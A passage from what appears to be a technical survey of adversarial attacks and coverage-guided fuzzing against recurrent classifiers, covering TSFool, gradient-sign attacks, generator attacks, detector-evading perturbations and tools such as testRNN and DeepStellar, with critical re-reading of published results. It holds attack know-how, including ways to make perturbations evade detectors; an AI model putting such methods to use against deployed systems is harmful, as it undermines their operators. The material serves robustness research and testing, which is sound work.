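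The successful attackers, who targeted logs and text, could also see which changes had worked, while the others could not. None of these studies varied one factor while keeping the rest fixed, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### An automaton that imitates the network

TSFool uses an imitation of the victim to find inputs for which the two models give different outputs. The attacker uses these inputs as a guide to where the victim is weak.

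The imitation is a weighted automaton, a table of states with probabilities for moving between them. To extract it from a recurrent classifier, the attacker:

1. Divides the range of possible readings into narrow intervals, each about a tenth as wide as the average difference between neighbouring readings.
2. Runs labelled series through the network and records its output after every time step. Outputs with the same leading labels and similar confidence form one state.
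3. Counts, for each interval, how often a reading in that interval moved the network from one state to another.
4. Averages the network's predictions in each state.

Suppose the automaton has two states, "probably normal" and "probably abnormal", and starts in the normal one. The attacker has recorded these movements:

| Reading | From normal to abnormal | From abnormal to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% |
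| High | 50% | 10% |

For a series of one low reading followed by two high ones, the probability of being in the abnormal state is 10% after the first reading, 54% after the second and 72% after the third. If the network's confidence in "abnormal" averaged 10% in the normal state and 90% in the abnormal one, the automaton's final answer is "abnormal" with 67% confidence.

The automaton treats all readings in an interval alike and averages over every series that passed through it, so it loses fine distinctions that the network makes. When the network misclassifies a series and the automaton classifies it correctly, *TSFool* takes this as a sign that the series looks typical of its class and that the error lies in the network. An attacker with labels already knows which series the network misclassifies, so the attack uses the automaton only to choose among them. On ECG200, the LSTM misclassified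 26 of 100 series, and the attack apparently used seven of them.

The method's developers call it "gray-box" because of step 2. Extraction is black-box if the recurrent model returns an output after every step, or if it accepts series of any length, which lets an attacker send the first reading, then the first two, and so on. In these cases it takes one query per time step, or 9,600 for the ECG200 test set. If the model accepts only complete series of fixed length, the attacker needs its hidden states and output function.

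### From a known error to new ones

For each series chosen in this way, the attacker finds the nearest correctly classified series with the same true label. The network's decision boundary must lie between the two. The attacker samples points on the line between them, keeps the neighbouring pair where the network's label changes, and repeats the sampling between that pair until the gap is tiny.

Suppose the toy alarm should go off for both (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.36, 0.64, 0.2), but its score for the second is −0.03, so it stays silent. Halving the gap between them four times places the boundary between 75% and 81.25% of the way from the first input to the second. At 75%, the readings are (0.370, 0.630, 0.225) and the score is 0.0025, just enough to set off the alarm.

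The attacker adds noise to this last correctly classified point, equal to one more small step in the same direction. In the example, this lowers the score to −0.006 and silences the alarm. To get several adversarial inputs from one pair, the attacker randomly leaves out the noise at some time steps, though some of these variants fail. Leaving it out at the first reading still silences the alarm, but leaving it out at the last gives a score of 0.0006, and the alarm goes off.

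This resembles the binary search that many label-only attacks start with, except that both endpoints here have the same correct label, so the points between them probably do too.

### The camouflage coefficient

A small change does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same, especially for a series that was already close to another class. *TSFool* therefore introduces a measure that compares an altered series with both classes:

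C = (distance to own class / spread of own class) / (distance to wrong class / spread of wrong class).

The distance is measured from the altered series to the class's average series, and the spread is the average distance of the class's members from that same average. Suppose an altered heartbeat lies 3 units from the average of its own class, whose spread is 2.5, and 4 units from the average of the wrong class, whose spread is 2. Then C = (3/2.5) / (4/2) = 0.6, and the heartbeat fits its own class better. If the wrong class had a spread of 5, C would be 1.5. The network's new label would then look reasonable, and *TSFool* counts any value above 1 as a failure of camouflage.

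In a test of the measure, 65 volunteers compared seven altered ECG200 series with the two classes. Most volunteers chose the original class for five of the series and the LSTM's wrong class for the other two. Of all answers, 57% favoured the original class. This result modestly supports the measure, and ECG200 was the dataset on which TSFool had its best coefficient, 0.63. On two of the ten datasets, TSFool's average coefficient was above 1, at 1.13 and 1.60.

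### Results on ten datasets

The averages below leave out each method's best and worst dataset. The change is a share of the data's range.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Seconds per altered series | Change | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a ResNet | No queries | 19.54% | Not reported | 7.68% | 1.20 |
| Boundary Attack | Label-only | 79.01% | 9.0 | 3.04% | 0.88 |
| HopSkipJump | Label-only | 83.17% | 12.3 | 3.86% | 0.89 |
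| TSFool | Grey-box | 87.76% | 0.023 | 4.63% | 0.81 |

TSFool had the highest success rate and was more than 500 times as fast as HopSkipJump. Only FGSM, which needs the model's gradients, was faster. The 2022 version of the paper gave a much lower average success rate, 39.05% on 22 datasets.

The other attacks had to target every test series, including those that the LSTM had already misclassified. The earlier figures for HopSkipJump suggest that flipping such a series to the correct label did not count as a success. TSFool chooses its own targets, which are all correctly classified and close to a known error.

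The TSFool attack also makes many altered series from each target. Its code defaults to 20 per pair, and *TSFool* used the default settings, so the 3,220 altered series in the comparison would come from only 161 pairs. The 100% success rate on GunPoint comes from four pairs, and the 88.3% rate on another dataset comes from three. In a separate test on two-channel data, another 100% success rate comes from 20 variants of a single pair.

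Dividing the running time by the number of variants also makes the attack look faster. The average is about half a second per pair, so HopSkipJump takes roughly 27 times as long.

The time probably includes extracting the automaton, although this is not stated. Multiplying the time per series by the number of series gives 3.7 seconds both for a dataset with three pairs and for one with 20 pairs, where the series are the same length. Since the total hardly depends on the number of pairs, a large part of it is probably fixed, and extraction is the obvious candidate. In the published code, a single call performs both the extraction and the attack.

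When the study ran the other attacks on TSFool's targets, HopSkipJump succeeded on 83.2%, with changes of 5.2%. In this fairer comparison, TSFool's lead over HopSkipJump is almost unchanged, at less than five percentage points, and is based on a small number of distinct series. Boundary Attack fell to 39.3%, from 79.0% on the full test sets, although these targets should have been easier. The study gives no reason for the drop.

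TSFool also needs inputs that the victim model already misclassifies. The *TSFool* code requires a label for every series it receives, and the attack has no starting point if the model classifies them all correctly. The developers reply that the errors can come from any real input, not just a test set. An outsider would still have to collect enough correctly labeled inputs to find some errors.

### The version that attacks every input

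An extended version of TSFool no longer chooses targets. It moves each test series towards the nearest of the misclassified series that the automaton picked out. The published averages over all ten datasets are a success rate of 83.93%, a change of 10.71% and a time of 0.05 seconds per series. Leaving out the best and worst datasets, as for the other attacks, gives a success rate of 85.6% and a change of 10.4%.

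HopSkipJump still takes about 250 times as long, even though the success rates match one altered series per input, so quickly produced variants no longer lower the time. But the change is more than twice as large as with chosen targets, and nearly three times as large as HopSkipJump's.

The higher success rate is less certain. On ECG200, the extended version reached 92.0% and HopSkipJump 74.0%, but HopSkipJump had probably fooled the LSTM on all 74 series that the LSTM had classified correctly. If the extended version was scored the same way, its 92 successes may include up to 26 series that the LSTM had already misclassified before the attack, and it may have fooled the LSTM on as few as 66 of the other 74.

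## Search compared with gradient-sign attacks

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient from the model's equations, without having to estimate slopes or probe for a boundary. If the model is recurrent, the attacker first has to unroll the network over time.

### Gradients through an unrolled network

A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself, so a diagram of the computation contains a loop, and the chain rule of calculus can't be applied to a loop directly. Papernot and colleagues remove the loop by writing out a copy of the update for every time step. For three elements,

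h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3).

Unrolling the recurrent model gives an ordinary deep network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. The attacker runs this network forwards to get the output, then backpropagates from the loss to get its gradient with respect to each input.

One backward pass through the toy alarm, h_t = −0.5·h_{t−1} + x_t, computes the slope of the loss with respect to all three readings. The alarm ends at h_3 = 0.1, where the slope with respect to h_3 is about −0.48. The last reading, x_3, enters h_3 directly, so its slope is also −0.48. Each step further back multiplies the slope by −0.5, which gives 0.24 for x_2 and −0.12 for x_1.

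Papernot and colleagues also used the unrolled network to change chosen parts of a sequence output. They computed the effect of every input step on every output step, then looked for inputs with a large effect on the output step they wanted to change and little effect on the others. Their test model read ten steps of random numbers and returned ten steps, and they built the data so that outputs depended on inputs one or two steps earlier. To change one value at output step 5 and another at step 8, they mainly altered one value at input step 4 and one at step 6. They gave only this example and no success rate.

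### Whether recurrence prevents differentiation

*TSFool* attributes the poor results of earlier attacks on recurrent classifiers to the loop in these models, which it says "prevents direct model differentiation", and cites Papernot and colleagues for the point. Papernot and colleagues do describe the loop as an obstacle, but they then remove it.

Developers train recurrent networks by differentiating the unrolled graph with respect to the weights. A gradient attack differentiates the same graph with respect to the inputs, so anyone who has the parameters of a network trained this way can compute the gradients for an attack. The usual building blocks, such as tanh, are smooth everywhere. Anand and Pappas note that all the components of their state space forecaster are smooth, and use this to justify attacking it with PGD.

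*TSFool* also makes a weaker claim, that unrolling is inefficient and hard to scale to long series. Unrolling does take memory and time, because the attacker has to store the state after every step and work back through the steps in order. But the time was short in the study's own tests. FGSM took an average of 0.0018 seconds per series, and 0.0028 seconds on the 150-step series of GunPoint. PGD, with a default of 100 iterations, took 0.13 seconds, while HopSkipJump, which uses no gradients, took 12.3 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on DeepSpeech worked back through about 250 frames for a five-second clip, and it was slow but succeeded on every attempt.

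Unstable gradients are a more serious difficulty. The gradient for an early reading can shrink or grow as it passes back through the time steps, just as a change to that reading can on its way forward. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a shrinking gradient doesn't stop it unless the value rounds to zero. But it also means that FGSM changes a reading with a gradient of 0.0001 by as much as one with a gradient of 1. If the early readings have little effect on the output, much of the change makes the attack more visible without helping it succeed.

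A very large gradient may approximate the loss well only over a tiny distance, so a full step of ε can overshoot. PGD reduces this problem by taking smaller steps.

### Sign steps on words

Moving a word's embedding by a gradient-sign step rarely produces the embedding of another word. Papernot and colleagues attack their review classifier, which has a dictionary of 10,000 words, each represented by 128 numbers. To replace a word, they compute how the current label's score changes with each of the 128 numbers and keep only the signs. They then subtract the current word's embedding from each dictionary word's and choose the word whose difference has signs closest to those that should lower the score. They repeat this for other words until the label changes. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to choose the next word to replace.

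The earlier figure of about 9 replaced words out of 71 comes from this procedure. It applies to reviews from the training set, all of which the model had classified correctly before the attack.

Restricting the change to real words loses much of the gradient's guidance. If the 10,000 words lay in random directions from the current one, even the best would match only about two-thirds of the gradient's 128 signs. The distance to the new word also varies, and a gradient is reliable only for small changes.

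Keeping only the gradient's signs can lead the attacker to a worse replacement word. When every number can move by up to ε, moving each one by the full amount in the direction its sign indicates is the best attack on a linear model. This no longer holds when the attacker has to choose from a fixed list of words. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the current label's score has slopes of 0.1 and 2 with respect to them, so decreasing either number lowers the score. One candidate word changes the numbers by −1 and −0.1, which lowers the score by only about 0.3. Another changes them by +0.2 and −1, which lowers the score by about 1.98. The sign rule picks the first candidate because it decreases both numbers.

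A black-box search avoids this problem by querying the model with each candidate and measuring its effect on the output. A white-box attacker can combine the two methods by using the gradient to shortlist words and then running the model on each one.

### FGSM and PGD in two studies

Sensor readings need no such conversion, so FGSM and PGD apply directly. Yet their measured success on LSTMs varies enormously:

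| | *TSFool* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Ten single-sensor datasets | UWave, three channels |
| Labels | Two on six of the datasets | Eight |
| Goal | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
| Limit per reading (ε) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 11.4% |
| PGD | 76.8% | 21.6% |
| Best black-box search | 83.2% (HopSkipJump) | 27.3% (BlackTreeS) |

The main reason is probably that with two labels any change of label is a success, while on UWave the attacker has to reach one particular label out of seven. Among Ding and colleagues' datasets, BlackTreeS likewise did better on those with fewer labels, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

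The studies also count successes differently, since *TSFool* appears to include series that the LSTM had already misclassified before the attack. On PPOC, a set of bone outlines, FGSM's success rate was 42.3%, and up to half of those successes may be such series. In a targeted attack, a series that was already misclassified counts only if its wrong label happens to match the chosen one.

Both studies set ε to 0.3, but the same ε can allow changes of very different sizes. In *TSFool*, FGSM changed the series by 8% of the data's range on CBF, a set of simulated series, and by 72% on PPOAG, another set of bone outlines. The average change was 37.13%, which may well be large enough to alter the correct label. FGSM's average camouflage coefficient was 1.08, above the limit of 1, so its success rate of 72.12% is weak evidence of how often it produced valid adversarial inputs.

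The choice of inputs also matters. When *TSFool* ran FGSM only on the series that its own attack had selected, FGSM's success rate rose to 83.9%, slightly above HopSkipJump's 83.2%, but the average change rose to 77% of the data's range.

The attacked models also differ. Ding and colleagues' LSTM has a hidden state of only 20 numbers and reads 315 time steps. On the same data and with the same goal, FGSM succeeded on 43.2% of series against their convolutional network, almost four times its rate against the LSTM. Both of their recurrent models were harder to attack than the other three models, but *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found recurrent models highly susceptible. The studies differ too much for either result to support a general ranking of model types.

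BlackTreeS's lead over PGD on the LSTM is also small. BlackTreeS succeeded on 24 of the 88 series and PGD on 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What a win over PGD means

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including running the same searches, and can also compute gradients. If the goal and the allowed changes are the same, and computing time is not a constraint, the best white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best black-box attack. When a search beats FGSM or PGD, the gradient attack was weak or badly tuned.

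The toy alarm shows how easily such a result can arise. After one round, HopSkipJump silenced the alarm with a change of length 0.103, while FGSM with ε = 0.1 silenced it with a change of length 0.173. The search made the shorter change only because ε was larger than necessary. FGSM with ε = 0.058 also silences the alarm, with a change of length 0.100. A step along the gradient itself, instead of its signs, needs a change of length only 0.087.

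In Ding and colleagues' tests against their convolutional network, AutoZOOM succeeded on every series and PGD on 58.0%, even though AutoZOOM estimates gradients from queries and PGD computes them exactly. An attacker with the exact gradient could follow the same steps as AutoZOOM with better information, so AutoZOOM's lead must come from something else, such as the number or size of the steps. Ding and colleagues don't give these settings for PGD.

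AutoZOOM probably also made larger changes than PGD on the LSTM, where a detector that reacts to the overall size of a change flagged 90.9% of AutoZOOM's altered series and 27.3% of PGD's. Even so, AutoZOOM succeeded slightly less often than PGD on that model.

In *TSFool*, the sign attacks could change each reading by at most 0.3, while HopSkipJump has no such limit and starts from an input that is already misclassified. A white-box attack that minimises distance would be a fairer comparison. The study included one, the Carlini and Wagner attack, but ran it for only ten iterations, the software library's default. That attack succeeded on 69.9% of series, with an average change of 5.2% of the range.

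*TSFool* tested other settings on ECG200 and reports that the defaults were at or near the best value in 13 of 16 tests. The three exceptions were the values of ε for FGSM, PGD and Auto-Attack. Qi and colleagues ran the same three attacks on state space models.

Auto-Attack is designed to avoid poor tuning and misleading gradients, and one of its four parts is a black-box search. Auto-Attack and HopSkipJump both matched the LSTM's original accuracy exactly on four of the six two-class datasets, which suggests that they flipped every label there, while PGD did not match it on any. HopSkipJump therefore loses much of its lead on these datasets when compared with a better white-box attack than PGD.

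Attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. *MorphStrata* (2026), which tests a defence for time-series forecasters, uses a version of FGSM that adds random noise of up to ε and then takes one gradient-sign step of 0.02. Ordinary FGSM takes a step of ε, so when ε is 0.5 its step is 25 times as large. On a linear model, it would also do 25 times as much damage, leaving aside the noise, which is as likely to reduce the damage as to add to it.

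Black-box search is still useful to someone who has the gradients, because it can reveal that they are misleading. SimBA may have done this on the forecaster TimeMoE. A developer who ran only PGD would have overestimated that model's robustness.

### A generator trained on gradients

A newer type of attack does its gradient computation in advance. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the generator, to produce a change for any series in a single pass. During training, the generator produces a change, the victim model classifies the altered series, and the gradient of the loss flows back through the victim to adjust the generator. The victim's weights stay fixed. An iterated version applies the generator several times, with a fraction of ε at each step.

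Training the generator requires white-box access, so Baronov and colleagues' description of the setting as black-box applies only to the finished generator. In a variant, the generator instead learns to imitate a stored set of iterated FGSM attacks, but producing those attacks still requires the victim's gradients.

The table shows how often each attack changed an LSTM's predicted label on three two-class datasets. Iterated FGSM here means ten steps of PGD without a random starting point. The two right-hand columns give the best result from any generator tested.

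| Dataset | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | GENADA | Iterated GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons (electricity use) | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry (food spectra) | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |

Iterated FGSM did best on two of the datasets. On PowerCons, ten steps did much worse than one, which is a sign of a poorly tuned attack. An attacker who makes the first step full size and keeps the best result can't do worse than FGSM within the same limit.

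The iterated generator fooled the LSTM on 67.4% of the PowerCons series, compared with 11.3% for iterated FGSM. Baronov and colleagues give the limit on the change to each reading only as a range, from 0.3 to 0.4. If both attacks used the same limit, at least two-thirds of the series could be changed to fool the LSTM, and iterated FGSM missed most of them, so its success rate does not measure the LSTM's robustness.

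Results on Strawberry also suggest that iterated FGSM leaves room for improvement. Baronov and colleagues argue that a generator that imitates the attack perfectly can't beat it, yet one of their imitators beat it on two of the three victim models.

The PowerCons result may occur because the loss is flat or uneven near the original series, so small steps get stuck where a single large one does not. There are several standard remedies. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) says that PGD's random start is more reliable than starting from the original, and that momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, helps an attack escape poor local maxima. AutoPGD adjusts its step size automatically. Kocal and colleagues run it alongside Boundary Attack and five other attacks on 14 models, including an LSTM and a GRU, which is a better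 basis for comparison than FGSM alone.

The generator's main advantage is speed. Once trained, it needs no backward pass through the victim model, so it can alter many series quickly. Baronov and colleagues' time comparison leaves out the training, which ran for up to 200 passes through the data. For a handful of series, running the gradient attack directly would probably take less total time.

### Gradient attacks that avoid detection

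Sokerin and colleagues build their penalty for detectable changes into the formula for iterated FGSM:

x_{k+1} = x_k + ε·sign(∇[L − α·log D(x_k)]).

Here D is the detector's estimate of the probability that the series has been attacked, and α sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The detector's training starts with strong attacks, which are weakened by 20% at a time until its accuracy falls to 90%.

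The damage score is 1 minus the victim's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms. The concealment score is 1 minus the detector's F1. Across four models and six datasets, plain iterated FGSM averaged 0.861 for damage and 0.239 for concealment. With the detector in the formula, the averages were 0.744 and 0.878, so the attack did less damage but was much harder to detect.

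The gain was smaller on RNNAttention, the recurrent model in the study. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low, averaged 0.24 on this model for plain iterated FGSM and 0.63 for the concealed version. On the other three models, the concealed version averaged between 0.80 and 0.87. On PowerCons, concealment raised the harmonic mean against RNNAttention only from 0.376 to 0.379.

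These scores are somewhat optimistic because Sokerin and colleagues report the best iteration and settings for each attack. They chose the concealed attack's settings from 24 combinations of ε and α, while the plain attack has no α to tune. The overall improvement, from 0.300 to 0.786, is too large for this selection to be the main explanation.

Adding the detector did not help SimBA in the same way. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that SimBA's random changes leave no regular pattern for a detector to learn, so the detector gives the search little guidance.

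## Fuzzing and coverage-guided testing of recurrent models

Fuzzing, a method from software testing, is less directed than the searches described so far, which all aim at a wrong output. The tester alters inputs at random, runs the program on them and looks for failures. Coverage-guided fuzzing also records which parts of the program's behaviour the tests have reached, and creates new tests by altering the inputs that reached something new. The tester is usually the model's developer, so many of these tools read hidden states or gradients that an outsider could not see.

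The basic loop has four steps:

1. Take an input from a queue, which at first contains only ordinary inputs, called seeds.
2. Mutate it with a small change that should leave the correct answer the same.
3. Run the model. If the output is wrong, save the input as a failure.
4. If the output is right but the input reached new behaviour, add it to the queue. Otherwise discard it.

The loop stops when time runs out or coverage reaches a target. For classifiers, step 3 usually tests whether the model gives the mutated input a different label from its seed while the mutation stays within a set limit.

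### What counts as new behaviour

For ordinary software, coverage is typically the share of lines or branches that the tests have executed. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same operations on different numbers, so researchers base coverage on those numbers instead. Neuron coverage, the earliest measure of this kind, is the share of neurons whose output has passed a threshold in at least one test. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which introduced coverage-guided fuzzing for neural networks, instead stores the activations from earlier tests and treats an input as new if its activations are far enough from all of them. When choosing what to mutate next, TensorFuzz can favour recently added inputs because they are thought more likely to produce new coverage (*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022)).

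A recurrent model has a hidden state after every step, so a test produces a path of states instead of a single set of activations. Suppose the tester divides the state of the toy alarm, h_t = −0.5·h_{t−1} + x_t, into intervals: A from 0 to 0.25, B from 0.25 to 0.5, and C from 0.5 to 0.75. The path starts in A because h_0 is 0.

| Input | Readings | States | Path | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | A, B, B, A | Goes off |
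| Mutant 1 | (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.5, 0.35, 0.125 | A, C, B, A | Goes off |
| Mutant 2 | (0.4, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.4, 0.5, 0.05 | A, B, C, A | Goes off |

Mutant 1 is the first to enter C, so the fuzzer keeps it, although its final state has moved further from zero. Mutant 2 is halfway to silencing the alarm, but it enters no new interval, so the fuzzer discards it. This loses a useful input, because lowering the last reading of mutant 2 to 0.2 would have given a final state of −0.05.

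A fuzzer that counts transitions between intervals would have kept both mutants, because no earlier test had moved from B to C. Transition coverage therefore makes finer distinctions than state coverage, but neither measures how close an input is to failure.

### What each tool needs to see

Random mutation needs only the model's outputs. TensorFuzz can also be black-box, or nearly so, if it tracks only the output layer's scores. Most coverage measures need more than the outputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, classifies 73% of the measures as grey-box, 14% as white-box and 13% as black-box.

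The two main fuzzers for recurrent models are both grey-box. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents testRNN, a tool for LSTMs. *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network* (Du, Xie and colleagues) describes DeepStellar, which works on LSTMs and GRUs. DeepStellar grew out of DeepCruiser, a tool for speech recognisers introduced in *Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018).

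Two other tools compute gradients. DLFuzz mutates an input to increase both neuron coverage and the difference from the original (*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, 2022). *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to the states of a recurrent network.

| Tool | Source of the changes | What it reads | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | Noise or random edits | Outputs | Label-only |
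| TensorFuzz on the output layer | Random mutation | Output scores | Close to score-based |
| testRNN | Noise or random edits, some selected for coverage | Hidden states and gates | Grey-box |
| DeepCruiser, DeepStellar | Fixed types of transformation | Hidden states | Grey-box |
| DLFuzz | Gradients | Neurons and gradients | White-box |
| RNN-Test | Gradients | Hidden states, cell states and gradients | White-box |

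Whether testRNN is classified as white-box or black-box depends on the version. The earlier version, described in *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), mutates images by following the gradient, which requires white-box access. The later version adds random noise instead.

### testRNN's coverage measures

testRNN tracks the hidden state and the forget gate, which sets how much of the old memory an LSTM keeps. It has three measures, each with thresholds based on the values seen on the training data:

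- **Boundary coverage** counts a time step as covered once a test has pushed the average forget gate at that step close to the top of its usual range.
- **Step-wise coverage** counts a time step as covered once a test has made the hidden state change sharply there.
- **Temporal coverage** follows the sum of the hidden state's entries over time. It cuts this curve into five stretches and labels each one low, medium or high, which gives 3^5 = 243 possible patterns. Coverage is the share of patterns that have occurred.

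To measure a change in the hidden state, testRNN adds up the positive and negative entries separately. If the state goes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) to (0.1, −0.6, 0.3), the positive sum falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the negative sum from −0.2 to −0.6. The change is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A single sum over all the entries would also change by 0.8 here, but it would miss changes in which a positive and a negative entry grow in magnitude by the same amount.

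These measures are harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. With 5,000 tests made from images of a single handwritten digit, neuron coverage reached 93% but boundary coverage only 10%. When the seeds included all ten digits, neuron coverage rose to 100% and boundary coverage to 95%. Boundary coverage is therefore better at identifying a test suite that exercises only one kind of input.

### Random and targeted mutation

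testRNN adds random noise to images and video. For text, it replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. Huang and colleagues state that all four text operations preserve the meaning, but deleting "not" from a review can reverse it.

When random mutation stops raising coverage, testRNN can switch to targeted mutation. It takes the test that came closest to meeting an unmet coverage condition, mutates it several times, keeps the closest mutants, and repeats. Huang and colleagues call this a genetic algorithm, though it has no crossover. Unlike the genetic attacks described earlier, it selects for coverage, and any adversarial inputs are a by-product.

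The table compares the two kinds of mutation. Each run used 200 seeds and 10,000 tests, and the results are averages over five runs. The last column gives the number of seeds that produced at least one adversarial input.

| Model | Mutation | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal | Adversarial inputs | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random | 57% | 52% | 66% | 226 | 18 |
| Handwritten digits | Targeted | 100% | 100% | 79% | 244 | 32 |
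| IMDB film reviews | Random | 84% | 40% | 77% | 308 | 88 |
| IMDB film reviews | Targeted | 100% | 58% | 82% | 367 | 97 |
| Video clips | Random | 82% | 90% | 31% | 3,613 | 112 |
| Video clips | Targeted | 100% | 100% | 66% | 4,201 | 156 |

On the digits, targeted mutation met every boundary and step-wise condition but found only 8% more adversarial inputs, compared with 16% to 19% more on the other two models. Coverage had a larger effect on how widely the failures were spread, at least on the digits, where the number of affected seeds rose from 18 to 32. Part of that gain may come from larger perturbations, since their average size also rose, from 1.18 to 1.50.

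Huang and colleagues give the limit on a change to a digit as 0.01 in Euclidean distance, so the average change of 1.18 would be far too large to count. The two figures are presumably in different units.

The video results are less informative about recurrent networks. The video model passes each frame through a convolutional network before the LSTM, and testRNN adds noise to the frames, so many of the errors may arise in the convolutional network.

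Dividing by the number of seeds gives a success rate that can be compared with those of other attacks. With about 50 tests per seed, targeted mutation succeeded on 16% of the digits and 49% of the reviews. Score-based searches such as TextFooler flip the classification of almost every IMDB review, but use several hundred queries per review.

### A run of 10,000 tests

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes the log of a testRNN run on an LSTM that classifies small pictures of clothes. testRNN generated 10,000 samples in less than ten minutes and counted 1,606 of them as adversarial, but these came from only 51 seeds, an average of 31 each.

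| Samples so far | Adversarial | Neuron coverage | Step-wise | Boundary | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 149 (15%) | 100% | 14% | 10% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 366 (18%) | 100% | 24% | 33% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 1,606 (16%) | 100% | 43% | 71% | 98% |

Neuron coverage reached 100% within the first thousand samples, so it could not have guided the rest of the run. The other measures kept rising, while the share of adversarial samples stayed about the same. The tutorial introduces the run as an example of the genetic algorithm, but the printed command selects random mutation, so the logged results come mostly from random noise.

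The tutorial does not give the number of seeds, so the 51 cannot be turned into a success rate. The 51 is still more useful to a developer than the 1,606, because thirty noisy copies of one misclassified shirt probably have the same cause.

### A Markov chain of hidden states

DeepStellar measures coverage on a simplified map of the hidden states. To build it, the tester:

1. Runs training inputs through the network and records the hidden state after every step.
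2. Finds the few directions in which these states vary most, using principal component analysis, and keeps only the position along each of them.
3. Divides each direction into equal intervals, which splits the space into boxes. Three directions with ten intervals each give 1,000 boxes.
4. Counts how often the network moves from each box to each other box, and converts the counts into probabilities.

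If the network left a box 200 times and moved to a particular neighbour 50 of those times, the probability of that move is 25%. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. DeepStellar groups hidden states, while *TSFool* builds a similar automaton by grouping the network's outputs, which an outsider can sometimes see. DeepCruiser also makes the probabilities depend on the current input, which makes the model a Markov decision process.

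State coverage is the share of the boxes visited in training that the tests also visit. Transition coverage is the share of the moves between boxes seen in training that the tests also make. Weighted versions count common boxes and moves more heavily. DeepCruiser also counts boxes just outside the region seen in training, where an untested model may behave unpredictably. Du and colleagues also use the same map to detect attacks.

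### DeepCruiser on speech

Du and colleagues tested DeepCruiser on DeepSpeech, whose LSTM state has 2,048 numbers. The mutations imitate ordinary recording conditions by adding white noise, shifting the pitch, changing the speed or volume, filtering out high or low frequencies, trimming silence, or reducing the difference between loud and quiet passages. DeepCruiser may alter volume, speed and clarity at most once each, so that a human can still follow the words. A test fails if the transcript's error rate exceeds a threshold.

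DeepCruiser started from 100 recordings and in 12 hours raised state coverage from 26% to 43% on a coarse map of 553 states, and from 5.5% to 28% on a fine map of 263,106. The average error rate of the generated recordings was higher with finer maps. But the study had no unguided run of the same mutations for comparison, so its results can't show how many of the errors random testing would have found.

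Du and colleagues also applied random transformations to 100 correctly transcribed recordings to make 10,000 new ones. They compared the states the model visited on each new recording with those it visited on the original, and report that less overlap correlated strongly with more errors in the transcript. Larger distortions alone would produce this pattern, because they change both the hidden states and the transcript. The correlation therefore doesn't show that searching for unvisited states finds more errors than applying equally large random distortions.

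### DeepStellar on handwritten digits

The DeepStellar study does include a random baseline. It also includes DeepTest, which uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network.

| Guidance | LSTM: transitions covered | LSTM: adversarial inputs | GRU: transitions covered | GRU: adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 53% | 87,596 | 43% | 69,777 |
| Transitions | 96% | 41,614 | 94% | 35,228 |
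| None (random) | 74% | 2,219 | 72% | 19,738 |
| Neurons (DeepTest) | 26% | 300 | 21% | 244 |

State-guided testing found 39 times as many adversarial inputs as random testing on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. Du and colleagues call these inputs unique, but the count must include many variants of the same image, since the digit dataset has only 70,000 images.

Higher coverage did not consistently mean more adversarial inputs. Guidance by transitions matched or beat guidance by states on nearly every coverage measure in the study, but found about half as many adversarial inputs. Guidance by states also found far more adversarial inputs than random testing, even though it covered fewer transitions.

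Huang and colleagues later ran DeepStellar and testRNN on the same digit classifier, each with 100 seeds and 100,000 tests, and the large advantage was gone:

| Tool | Guidance | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStellar | States | 1,588 |
| DeepStellar | Transitions | 1,661 |
| testRNN | Random mutation | 1,778 |
| testRNN | Targeted mutation | 1,830 |

Random mutation found more adversarial inputs than either version of DeepStellar, and targeted mutation added only another 3%. This suggests that the 39-fold gain depended on the settings of the original experiment, perhaps including a weak random baseline. The comparison doesn't settle which tool is better, because it comes from testRNN's developers and the tools use different mutations. The number of adversarial inputs found by random mutation also differed by a factor of nine between the LSTM and the GRU, although the two networks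 were almost equally accurate.

### RNN-Test's inconsistent states

testRNN and DeepStellar mostly change inputs at random and use the hidden states to judge the results. RNN-Test uses the hidden states to calculate the change itself. Guo and colleagues designed it for models that return sequences, such as language models and speech recognisers, where there may be no single label to flip.

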